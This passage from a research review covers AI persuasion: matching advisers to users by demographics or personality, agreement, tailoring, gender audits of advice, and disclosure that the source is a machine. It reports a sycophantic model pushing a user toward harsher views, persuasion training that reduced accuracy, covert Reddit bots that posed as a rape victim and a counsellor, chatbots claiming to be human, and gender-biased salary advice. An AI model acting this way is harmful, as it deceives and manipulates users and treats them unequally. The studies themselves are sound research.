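A model that communicates only in writing can indicate a race only by stating it or by using words and subjects that people associate with the group. The experiment by Basoah and colleagues is the largest test of whether such a cue makes people take a language model's advice. Speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang relied more on the agent's suggestions when it used standard English than when it used their own variety. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard version more. These results are evidence against the idea that matching makes an adviser more persuasive, since the researchers measured whether people accepted the advice as well as how they rated the agent. But they don't show that people reject advisers from their own group, because participants may have found the dialect unconvincing or out of place in software.

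Asking a model to play a race can make the problem worse. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) combined an audit of AI companions with interviews, and focuses mainly on portrayals of race that turn into stereotypes. Its prompts suggest one way this can happen. They instruct one chatbot to play its assigned race and "naturally bring it up in conversation", in replies of 80 to 120 words. A human adviser seldom mentions her race while comparing phone contracts, but a chatbot that has to do so, with no personal experience to draw on, may fall back on food, festivals, slang and hardship.

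If a designer makes the cue fainter, users may not notice it. Pinhanez and colleagues had this problem with their African American synthetic voice, which most listeners could not identify. A voice can at least be authentic if it comes from recordings of a real speaker, whereas a written persona depends on what the model associates with the group. Members of that group are the users most likely to recognise a caricature, and they are also the people whom matching is supposed to persuade.

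*Stereotypically Yours* also used a second chatbot with no specified race, which had to politely decline to answer if a user asked about its race. This chatbot provides a neutral comparison, which most matching experiments lack.

### Personality

Eder and colleagues used GPT-5 to test matching by personality, which doesn't require giving the model a race or gender. Their prompts for the extroverted and introverted personas listed traits from a standard personality questionnaire and habits of speech, such as introverts' less frequent use of words about social life. A second model read 50 simulated conversations and identified the intended personality in 47, but it is less certain whether participants noticed it.

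Extroverts and introverts rated the extroverted model about equally. Introverts rated the introverted model lower than extroverts did on trust, competence and warmth, and the correlations between a participant's extroversion and these ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.26. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a model that was also reserved. People may also have become used to outgoing chatbots.

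Neither the model's personality nor its match with the participant's detectably changed how far people's opinions moved. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants moved 0.198 points towards the extroverted model's position and 0.200 points towards the introverted model's. In an earlier experiment by Peter Ruijten, which Eder and colleagues describe, dominant people gave higher ratings to a dominant restaurant-ranking system, and submissive people to a submissive one, but the match did not make either system more persuasive. Matching therefore raised ratings in Ruijten's experiment, whereas it lowered them in the experiment with extroverted and introverted models.

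Users may not recognise a spoken adviser's personality. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), listeners could tell extroverted from introverted agents when the voice was female, but not consistently when it was male. Users could therefore notice that an adviser shares their personality when it has one voice but miss it when it has another, even if the personality setting is the same.

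### Agreeing models get better ratings, but do they persuade?

Eder and colleagues found a much stronger effect when the model shared the user's opinion. Participants talked with the model for three to five minutes, then rated their trust in it and its persuasiveness on 5-point scales. The regression results imply that participants whose opinions were one point from neutral rated an agreeing model about half a point (about 0.5 SD) higher than a disagreeing one.

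Yet people moved further towards the model when it disagreed with them. The third column of the table gives the movement the regression predicts for people who began one point from neutral. The last column corrects for regression to the mean, assuming that people who answered the questions twice without a conversation would drift 15% of the way back to neutral.

| Starting opinion | Model's side | Movement towards the model | Movement after the correction |
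|---|---|---|---|
| For | For (agrees) | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Against | Against (agrees) | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| For | Against (disagrees) | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Against | For (disagrees) | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Before the correction, disagreeing models seem far more persuasive, with an average movement of 0.35 points compared with 0.05 for agreeing models. After the correction, both average 0.20. Nobody knows the true drift, but 15% is not implausible for four questions on topics that many people rarely think about. Disagreeing models were more persuasive if the true drift was below 15%, and agreeing models were if it was above.

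People who already agreed may also have had little reason to agree more strongly, even though few participants were at the end of the scale. For example, someone who supports higher taxes on the rich and hears three familiar arguments for them has learned nothing that would increase her support.

The conversations changed people's opinions. Among people who started out neutral, those who talked with the model arguing for the topic ended up 0.40 points away from those who talked with the model arguing against it. Regression to the mean can't explain this gap, because both groups started out neutral and people were randomly assigned to a model. The experiment can't show whether sharing the user's opinion made a model more or less persuasive, but it does show that a large advantage in ratings did not come with a clear advantage in influence.

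Ratings and opinion change most likely differ because people judge an argument partly by its conclusion. A user who already accepts the conclusion will probably find the argument convincing, even though it hasn't changed her mind. She may also be rating how much she liked talking with the chatbot more than its argument. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people talked with a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. They trusted the opposing chatbot least, at 4.56, compared with 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. But people who talked with the opposing chatbot tended to praise its reasoning and logic, while the others mostly praised the chatbot's friendliness, responsiveness and knowledge.

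A model that agrees with users might also influence them in ways that a few general survey questions miss. Eder and colleagues published a conversation in which a user who favoured limits on hate speech talked with a model that agreed. The model endorsed each remark and kept suggesting tougher penalties, and the user ended by saying that closing down media sites might be the only solution. The survey questions covered whether limits on hate speech were a good idea, not how severe they should be. One conversation is weak evidence, but it illustrates how agreement could push someone further in a direction they already favoured.

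In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants talked with a human or an AI adviser before deciding how much to donate. The human advisers resembled the participants because both came from the same population, while the AI came to resemble them by adapting to their views. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but their donations did not differ between the two advisers, or from those of people who received no advice.

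People don't always want an adviser who agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma.

| Adviser | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Shared their values but recommended the other option | 40% |
| Shared their values and recommended their own option | 31% |
| Recommended their own option for reasons they did not share | 29% |

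Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their outlook but had a different answer. This fits Gentry's suggestion that people find disagreement harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who sees things as they do. But participants were choosing whom to ask, so the result doesn't show whose advice they would have followed.

### Sharing a party without sharing an opinion

People who belong to the same group usually share opinions too, particularly in American politics, where a person's party is often enough to guess their position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied party and opinion separately, using a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. First, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. The chatbot then presented itself as a member of their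 own party or the other one and, independently of this, agreed or disagreed with them. A Democrat who opposed tariffs might meet a Republican chatbot that opposed them too.

The combination of the chatbot's party and its stance changed how people felt about the parties. Compared with people who met an agreeing chatbot from their own party, those who met a disagreeing one from their own party felt 2.3 points cooler towards that party. Those who met an agreeing chatbot from the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party and thought its members held views closer to their own. But participants' own positions did not detectably change in any condition, so sharing a party gave a disagreeing chatbot no visible advantage in persuasion.

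In terms of self-categorisation theory, people seem to have distanced themselves from their group instead of changing their minds. Participants who met a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reported a larger gap between their position and the party's. This was the only effect that remained when 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later.

A chatbot can't vote or belong to a party, and its instructions determined what it argued, so its opinion was no evidence of what real Republicans or Democrats think. It is therefore also surprising that people felt differently about the parties after talking with it. This suggests that a persona may affect how users see the group it imitates even when it doesn't make the advice more persuasive. If so, a stereotyped race-coded persona could influence what users believe about real people.

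Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may have kept their positions because they had chosen an issue they cared about and had just explained their view in writing. Eder and colleagues deliberately used low-stakes topics, which may be why opinions shifted in their experiment. So the result from Kim and colleagues doesn't rule out an effect of shared party on issues that users have thought about less. Kim and colleagues also instructed the chatbot to remain civil when it disagreed, and a more forceful one might have persuaded more people.

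In an experiment with 4,955 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4 write persuasive messages either in its ordinary manner or while imitating the language and beliefs of political partisans. On average, the role-play made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded readers. This experiment tested partisan writing rather than a conversation with a declared party member, but neither experiment suggests that adopting a party makes a model much more persuasive.

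### When the model seems to be on the other side

Users may respond more strongly to a model that seems to be against them than to one that resembles them. In a survey experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Those who first read a short message warning that the model was biased against their political party were persuaded 28% less than those who read a neutral message. They also argued back more and were less receptive.

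Removing a reason for distrust is different from adding a reason for trust, so this result doesn't show that a model should present itself as sharing the user's politics. The neutral message avoided the 28% loss without any claim to share the user's party. The warning also described the model as biased, not just different. That gives the user a reason to doubt the model's honesty, and theories of credibility would predict less persuasion even if she had never thought about the model's politics.

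A label that only identified the model as foreign had no detectable effect on persuasion. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told American adults that they would debate either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues analysed only the 403 people who could recall the model's name and country afterwards, so failure to notice the label can't explain the result.

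Participants' average agreement with the model's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. Part of this rise may be regression to the mean, because there was again no group without a conversation. The comparison between labels doesn't have this problem, and it showed no significant difference. Before the debate, people trusted the model labeled Chinese less, rating it lower for benevolence and integrity (d = 0.26) but not for competence. After the debate, they rated the two models as about equally objective.

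If users respond to the people behind an assistant rather than to its persona, a model labelled as an American company's should have persuaded Americans in this experiment more than one labelled as a Chinese company's. It did not, although the label did change how well-meaning the model seemed. But nationality is only one kind of group, and a patient might care more that Black physicians designed her health assistant than an American cares who built a debating chatbot.

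Liu's result doesn't contradict the effect of the bias warning. The published statistics imply that the experiment could rule out a label effect of about 5 points, nearly half of the total change. A 28% reduction would be only about 3 points, and with 403 people Liu and colleagues could easily have missed it.

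## Experiments and audits in which the model knows the user's demographics

In some experiments, a language model knew a person's age, gender and politics. The model used these traits to decide what to write and never claimed to share them, so the experiments test message tailoring, although people often cite them as evidence that similarity persuades. The two are easy to confuse because a matched persona and a tailored argument both require a list of the user's traits. Researchers sometimes add to the confusion by using theories about groups to predict the effects of tailoring. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tailored charity appeals to readers' age, gender, politics and religiosity. They cite social identity theory as one reason to expect such appeals to work, although their readers never learned who had written them.

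### Where the 81% figure comes from

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side, for example that students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to be more convincing.

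Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a 5-point scale before and after the debate. The table shows the odds that they agreed more with their opponent afterwards, relative to the odds for people who debated a human who didn't have the data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
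| GPT-4 with the data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure reflects both the switch from a human to GPT-4 and the addition of demographic data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) attributes the whole figure to personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) more accurately describes it as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters when it had the data.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the user's demographic data isolates the effect of tailoring. The odds were about 49% higher with the data (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). Salvi and colleagues give a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison but no interval. Working back from the p-value gives an interval from roughly 2% to 117%, so the true gain could be anything from negligible to very large. Their conclusion that GPT-4 with the data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it is stronger than a comparison of two groups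 of 150 people can support.

It's also unclear what GPT-4 did with the demographic data. Its vocabulary, length and readability were much the same whether or not it was given the participants' traits, so any benefit probably came from which arguments it chose. It can't have come from a shared identity, because GPT-4 claimed none and about three quarters of participants recognised it as an AI. Human debaters appealed to similarity more often than GPT-4 did, but this didn't make them more persuasive.

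### Larger experiments find a small gain or none

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personalisation far more precisely. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Without personalisation, the models shifted opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method of personalising added more than one point.

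| Change to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising its arguments | 0.43 |
| Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer post-training | 3.50 |

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. Personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The prompts and post-training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

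Even the 0.43 points can't all be attributed to demographics, because Hackenburg and colleagues never gave a model demographics alone. In the simplest method, the model received only the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The two methods that used special training added nine demographic and political details. Someone's reasons for a view probably help a persuader more than their age does.

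Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to isolating the effect of personal background. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message. Others read one written for them by a model that knew their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, income, occupation, home town and politics, among other things, but was told not to mention these traits. Both kinds of message changed attitudes, and the customised kind did no better. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two percentage points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

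To check how customisation had changed the text, Argyle and colleagues also had another model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, then compared the summaries. The customised messages were worded differently from the generic ones but made largely the same arguments. This makes the comparison cleaner, since neither group heard a stronger case. It may also explain why customisation had so little effect, if GPT-4 picked the same argument as the best one for a 30-year-old nurse and a 70-year-old farmer.

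An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues for readers whose demographic and political traits it was given. Averaged over the issues, the tailored messages moved readers by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.226). But on sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly more persuasive, moving readers by 11.94 points compared with 7.29 for the tailored one. Giving the model more traits didn't reliably help, and no single trait was more useful than another.

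Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what people in a group believe, or reduce them to a stereotype that puts them off. They also found that readers of a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to say that it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them. So even when a model knows many of a reader's traits, its writing may not seem much better suited to people like that reader.

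Salvi's result doesn't contradict these findings, since the lower end of its interval is close to zero. Tailoring might matter more in a debate, where the opponent can pick a new argument at each turn, though the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied also had several turns. More likely, the debate experiment overestimated the gain, as small experiments with barely significant results tend to do.

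### Demographics without opinions

In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a chatbot users' demographics separately from the effect of giving it their opinions. They had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified foods with a chatbot based on the DeepSeek-V3 model. They prompted the chatbot to act as an expert on these foods and showed participants a notice that an AI generated the answers. They gave the chatbot either no information about the participant, the participant's demographics (age, gender, education and region), the participant's opinion of how risky the foods were, or both the demographics and the opinion.

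Attitudes improved from 3.77 to 4.62 on a 7-point scale across all participants. The table shows how much more attitudes improved with each kind of personalisation than with the generic chatbot.

| What the chatbot knew | Extra change in attitude | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 | 0.494 |
| Views on risk | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Both | 0.193 | 0.031 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that personalisation works only when it combines demographics with information more closely related to the issue. The evidence is thin. Using both kinds of information beat using demographics alone by 0.133, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The p-value of 0.031 comes from one of three comparisons with the generic chatbot, and that result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

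The result for demographics alone is also imprecise, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.23. Participants differed little demographically, since 94% had some college education, 87% lived in cities and about three quarters were between 25 and 44. The chatbot would therefore receive similar descriptions of most of them and give similar answers. Tailoring to age or education might have a larger effect in a more varied population.

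Tailoring messages to people's beliefs seems more promising than tailoring them to demographics, but it begins to overlap with opinion agreement. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used such messages, about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism. These ratings, like those Eder and colleagues collected, may partly reflect prior agreement.

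### Writing for the wrong person, or for one's own group

Caffier and colleagues included messages tailored to someone else, a condition that most tailoring experiments lack. They sorted American readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each reader saw six short appeals for cancer charities and could share a 10-cent bonus among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the other half. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's own group, and some were tailored to a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

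In the first experiment, with 658 readers, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 readers, correctly tailored appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. Correct tailoring therefore helped only in the second experiment. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, so the difference must come from the new human writers, the new readers or chance.

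In the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues asked human writers to write the tailored appeals for "someone like you", so a correctly tailored appeal came from a member of the reader's own group. Readers rated these appeals at 4.53 for persuasiveness on a 7-point scale and generic human appeals at 4.40, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.5, which belongs to no group, scored 4.94 with its generic appeals. Belonging to the reader's group gave the human writers no clear advantage in what they wrote. But readers didn't know about the shared background, so the experiment doesn't show how knowing about it would have affected their ratings.

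GPT-4.5's correctly tailored appeals scored 4.93, the same as its generic ones, but its wrongly tailored appeals scored 4.55. Hackenburg and Margetts found a similar pattern in attitudes, with messages tailored to false traits moving readers by 3.12 points, half as much as generic messages. An assistant that infers a user's traits from her name or earlier questions will sometimes get them wrong, and if tailoring adds so little when it is right, the user may be better off with generic advice. Most real mistakes would be smaller, though, than those in the charity experiments, where the false profile usually differed from the true one on every trait.

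### Five days with a personalised model

All these experiments measured the effect of one short session, but people may use the same assistant for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had a profile of each person based on a long questionnaire about their demographics, personality, life events and hobbies. Another group's model had summaries of each person's earlier conversations. The control group's model had neither.

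Participants rated both personalised models as knowing them much better than the non-personalised one. They didn't feel closer to the personalised models or find them friendlier, and they weren't more willing to accept impossible suggestions from them in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew with each day of use, at about the same rate in all three groups.

On the first day, people with personalised models said they were less inclined to take the advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with a profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to have too much information about them too soon. The gap then narrowed. Judging from the published coefficients, it had roughly halved by the fifth day for people whose model had a profile. A single-session study would have overstated how much this kind of personalisation put people off the advice over the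 week.

However, the memory group showed nearly the same drop on a day when its model had no memories to use. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised models had extra instructions on how to personalise, which the control model lacked. Those instructions may have changed the advice, and if so, at least part of the drop did not come from what the models knew about users. The researchers also measured willingness to take advice by asking participants, and did not plan this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

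### When the advice itself changes

A user can't tell whether a model would have given someone else different advice. Researchers can test this with an audit, sending the model thousands of requests that are identical except for one detail. In two recent audits, the model's recommendations changed with the user's gender.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models for help negotiating a job offer. In 6,000 requests that stated the candidate's gender, men received salary targets $2,408 higher on average than women with the same age, occupation and qualifications. The researchers then sent 80,000 requests to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

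The models also recommended different priorities to women and men. In the open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, while 61% of the mentions of shares or stock options were in advice to men. When the four models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms, the odds of remote work ranking higher were more than twice as great for women as for men. Born and colleagues had 500 Americans rate how strongly each term was associated with caregivers or breadwinners. The gender differences in the models' advice correlated strongly with those ratings (rank correlation −0.71), although no request had mentioned children or preferences.

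To audit GPT-5.2's investment advice, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts about their finances and kept those that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random and sent the prompts to the model. The random labels let them separate the model's response to a stated gender from its response to what men and women ask. They did the same for race. The table shows the change in the share of savings that the model recommended putting into diversified share funds, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

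| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the prompt | Effect of the added label |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) |
| Black compared with White | +0.66 (0.21) | +0.03 (0.18) |
| Asian compared with White | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) |

About two thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote. Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more, while women mentioned debt and safe deposits more. The remaining third came from the gender label alone. The effect of any one piece of advice is small, but users might follow such advice for decades. In simulations of whole working lives, people who followed the advice given to men's prompts had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who followed the advice given to women's prompts. That figure includes the effect of differences in what men and women wrote.

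Race labels made almost no difference to the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more carefully against treating people differently by race, and warn that such training would affect how models respond to explicit statements of race. A name or a dialect might still change the advice. This matters for demographic matching because a user who writes in African American English gives the model information about herself without stating her race.

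These differences could be good tailoring. If women on average care more about flexible hours or take fewer financial risks, a model that knows only a user's gender might serve her better by assuming that she does too. Born and colleagues reply that this applies a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes. They also cite evidence that gender differences in preferences for family-friendly jobs shrink when people see how much those jobs reduce their later pay. Their reply is stronger for the salary target, since it is hard to think of a preference that would make a woman want less money for the same job. Neither audit tested whether users followed the advice.

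### Keeping the messenger apart from the message

The audits expose a problem for any experiment on matched advisers, because a model that knows it is advising a woman may recommend something different. A change in her behaviour may then come from the recommendation instead of the adviser's resemblance to her. Telling the model to play a woman may also change its advice, since this too adds a gender to the prompt, but neither audit tested that.

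The measure of influence can make this worse. Suppose a woman plans to ask for a salary of 100,000 dollars. A matched adviser that knows her gender suggests 104,000, a neutral one suggests 110,000, and she would settle on 103,000 after talking to either. Her weight of advice would be 3/4 = 0.75 with the matched adviser and 3/10 = 0.30 with the neutral one. The matched adviser would seem more than twice as influential, although she would raise her request by 3,000 dollars in both cases and the matched adviser suggested a lower salary.

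Testing male and female advisers with both male and female users removes part of the problem. If the model recommends $6,000 less to women with either persona, the reduction affects matched and mismatched women equally, so it cancels out of the matching effect when that effect is measured in dollars. Differences in content don't cancel if they depend on the combination of the adviser's and user's genders. For example, a model told that it is a woman advising a woman might bring up childcare, even if it wouldn't when told only its own gender or only the user's.

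The simplest solution is to write the advice once and change only the face, name or voice that delivers it, as Benadof and colleagues did with their dental videos. But a fixed script rules out the kind of conversation that seemed to help the Black doctors in Oakland.

Researchers who want to study real conversations can instead vary the identity the user sees separately from the identity the model is given. They would show some women a female adviser and others a male one, and independently tell the model that it is a woman or a man. Any effect of the displayed identity on persuasion would come from how users respond to the source, while any effect of the identity in the prompt would come from what the model wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues similarly separated the label from the author.

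Conversations can still diverge. People may write differently to an adviser they think is a woman, as they seemed to in the chats Combs and colleagues studied, and the model will respond to what they write. Researchers therefore also need to measure what the model says. They could record its recommendation, summarise its main argument, as Argyle and colleagues did, or count its factual claims. At 0.30 points per claim, a persona that led a model to make three more claims would add about 0.9 points of persuasion, twice the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalisation.

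Adjusting statistically for such differences afterwards works less well than preventing them. If a matched face makes a user comfortable enough to ask more questions, the model will give her more facts, and adjusting for the number of facts would remove part of the benefit of the match.

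## Studies that hide or disclose that the source is a machine

Self-categorisation theory implies that sharing users' demographic traits is most likely to make an AI adviser more persuasive when users think it is a person from their own group. In two field experiments, researchers placed accounts with invented identities among internet users who mostly thought they were dealing with other people. In later survey experiments, researchers told some participants that a chatbot was an AI and others that it was human, to test whether knowing it was an AI made it less persuasive.

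### Invented identities on Twitter

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) reported an experiment with 242 white men who had each aimed a racial slur against Black people at another Twitter user. Within a day, all but a control group of 51 received a reply saying that such language hurts real people. The reply came from an account whose name and cartoon portrait suggested either a white or a Black man. Some accounts had at most 10 followers, and others had 500 to 550 followers that Munger had bought. He called the accounts bots, but he controlled them himself and always sent the same sentence.

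Only replies from white accounts with many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the 50 men who received such a reply used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. After two months the effect was no longer detectable. A shared race therefore seemed to help only when the account also had many followers.

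Two problems weaken this result as evidence for matching. All the men were white, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared race from a general advantage of white accounts. The other three kinds of account also seemed to reduce slur use, by smaller amounts that were not significant. Finding a significant effect for one kind of account and not for the others doesn't show that their effects differ.

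Missing data add some doubt. About 18% of the men who heard from a popular white account dropped out of the data, compared with 4% of those who heard from a popular Black one. Munger counted men whose later tweets he couldn't collect as having stopped using the slur. This would overstate the white accounts' effect if some of the men had opened new accounts. When he assumed that these men's behavior hadn't changed, the effects were slightly smaller but otherwise similar.

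A mismatch may also have backfired. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, none of the replies reduced slur use, and those who received a reply from a Black account with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. Only three of the 242 men accused the accounts of being bots, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to an account that admitted it was automated.

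### Invented identities on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they decided not to publish, covers 478 posts that they randomly assigned to three kinds of reply.

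| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Models that also had the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| A model trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers varied the information they gave the models and how they trained them. Giving the models the poster's traits added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The large gap between the models and human users is harder to interpret, because the researchers did not assign posts to human users at random. Another model also picked each AI reply as the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human figure includes every direct reply, even careless ones.

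*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the accounts' comments and found that 42.9% contained a first-person claim to a demographic, professional or personal identity. These claims make the experiment seem relevant to matching, but it can't isolate their effect. The Zurich researchers did not randomise them, so they could appear wherever they suited the argument. The published comments also don't show which of the three conditions each one came from.

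Some of the claimed identities probably had little to do with similarity. One account posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A white reader doesn't share that identity, but may find the account more credible because they think a Black critic of the movement has more right to criticise it or less reason to be biased. To test for an effect of matching, researchers would need to compare each account's claimed traits with the poster's real ones, and would still have to explain why the model claimed those traits in that discussion.

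According to the draft, no user raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that everyone was fooled. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure members that a forum rule didn't forbid discussing fake accounts, so some users may have had suspicions they never posted.

### The dispute over consent

The forum's moderators objected in an announcement (CMV Mod Team, *META*, 2025) that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken a rule against undisclosed AI, and searched posters' histories for personal traits. The accounts had also posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The moderators said the researchers had switched from the value-based arguments that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

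The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people who know about a persuasion attempt behave differently, and that malicious users of AI would give no warning (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They said they had checked every comment for harm. The ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the project's leader a formal warning, though it described the risks as minimal (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

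An ethics specialist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) said that the trauma therapist persona would probably have ruled out a low-risk classification. The specialist also thought the researchers should have asked the moderators first, as they would ask a school's administration before doing research there.

Munger had not obtained consent for his Twitter experiment either. His university's review board approved it, and he argued that a telling-off from a stranger was within what Twitter users normally expect. A false story of rape is much harder to defend that way, and Munger later attacked the Zurich researchers in *Do not worry about ethical implications* for treating such a story as acceptable. Their argument from realism is also a poor defence of the false identities, because they never varied the identities systematically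 and so using them produced no usable evidence about whether a claimed identity persuades.

### Chatbots that say what they are

Survey experiments can test disclosure directly by changing only what people believe about the source. The largest of these, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 5,198 people to a chatbot or a video. The chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI.

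The two versions of the chatbot together raised support by 0.36 points on a 5-point scale, compared with a video on an unrelated subject. Posing as human made a difference of 0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.033, so it could have added or removed at most about 0.065 points, or 18% of the chatbot's effect. Five weeks later, the difference was 0.018 points among the 3,412 people who answered again.

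A third group watched a video of a real teacher explaining how his experience with undocumented students had led him to support the policy. The video raised support by 0.35 points, almost the same amount as the chatbot did. The teacher's first-hand experience therefore gave him no visible advantage over the chatbot, which had none, although a three-minute video and a conversation differ in many other ways.

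The comparison between the two chatbots includes everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they believed what it told them. If many people didn't believe the chatbot that claimed to be human, the two versions were much the same in practice. Disclosure might also reduce persuasion more outside research. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, points out that people may see an AI as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study. A voter who meets one on a campaign's website has more reason to be wary.

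Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The earlier result on disclosure may therefore not hold for current models.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The wording of each message was the same whatever the label.

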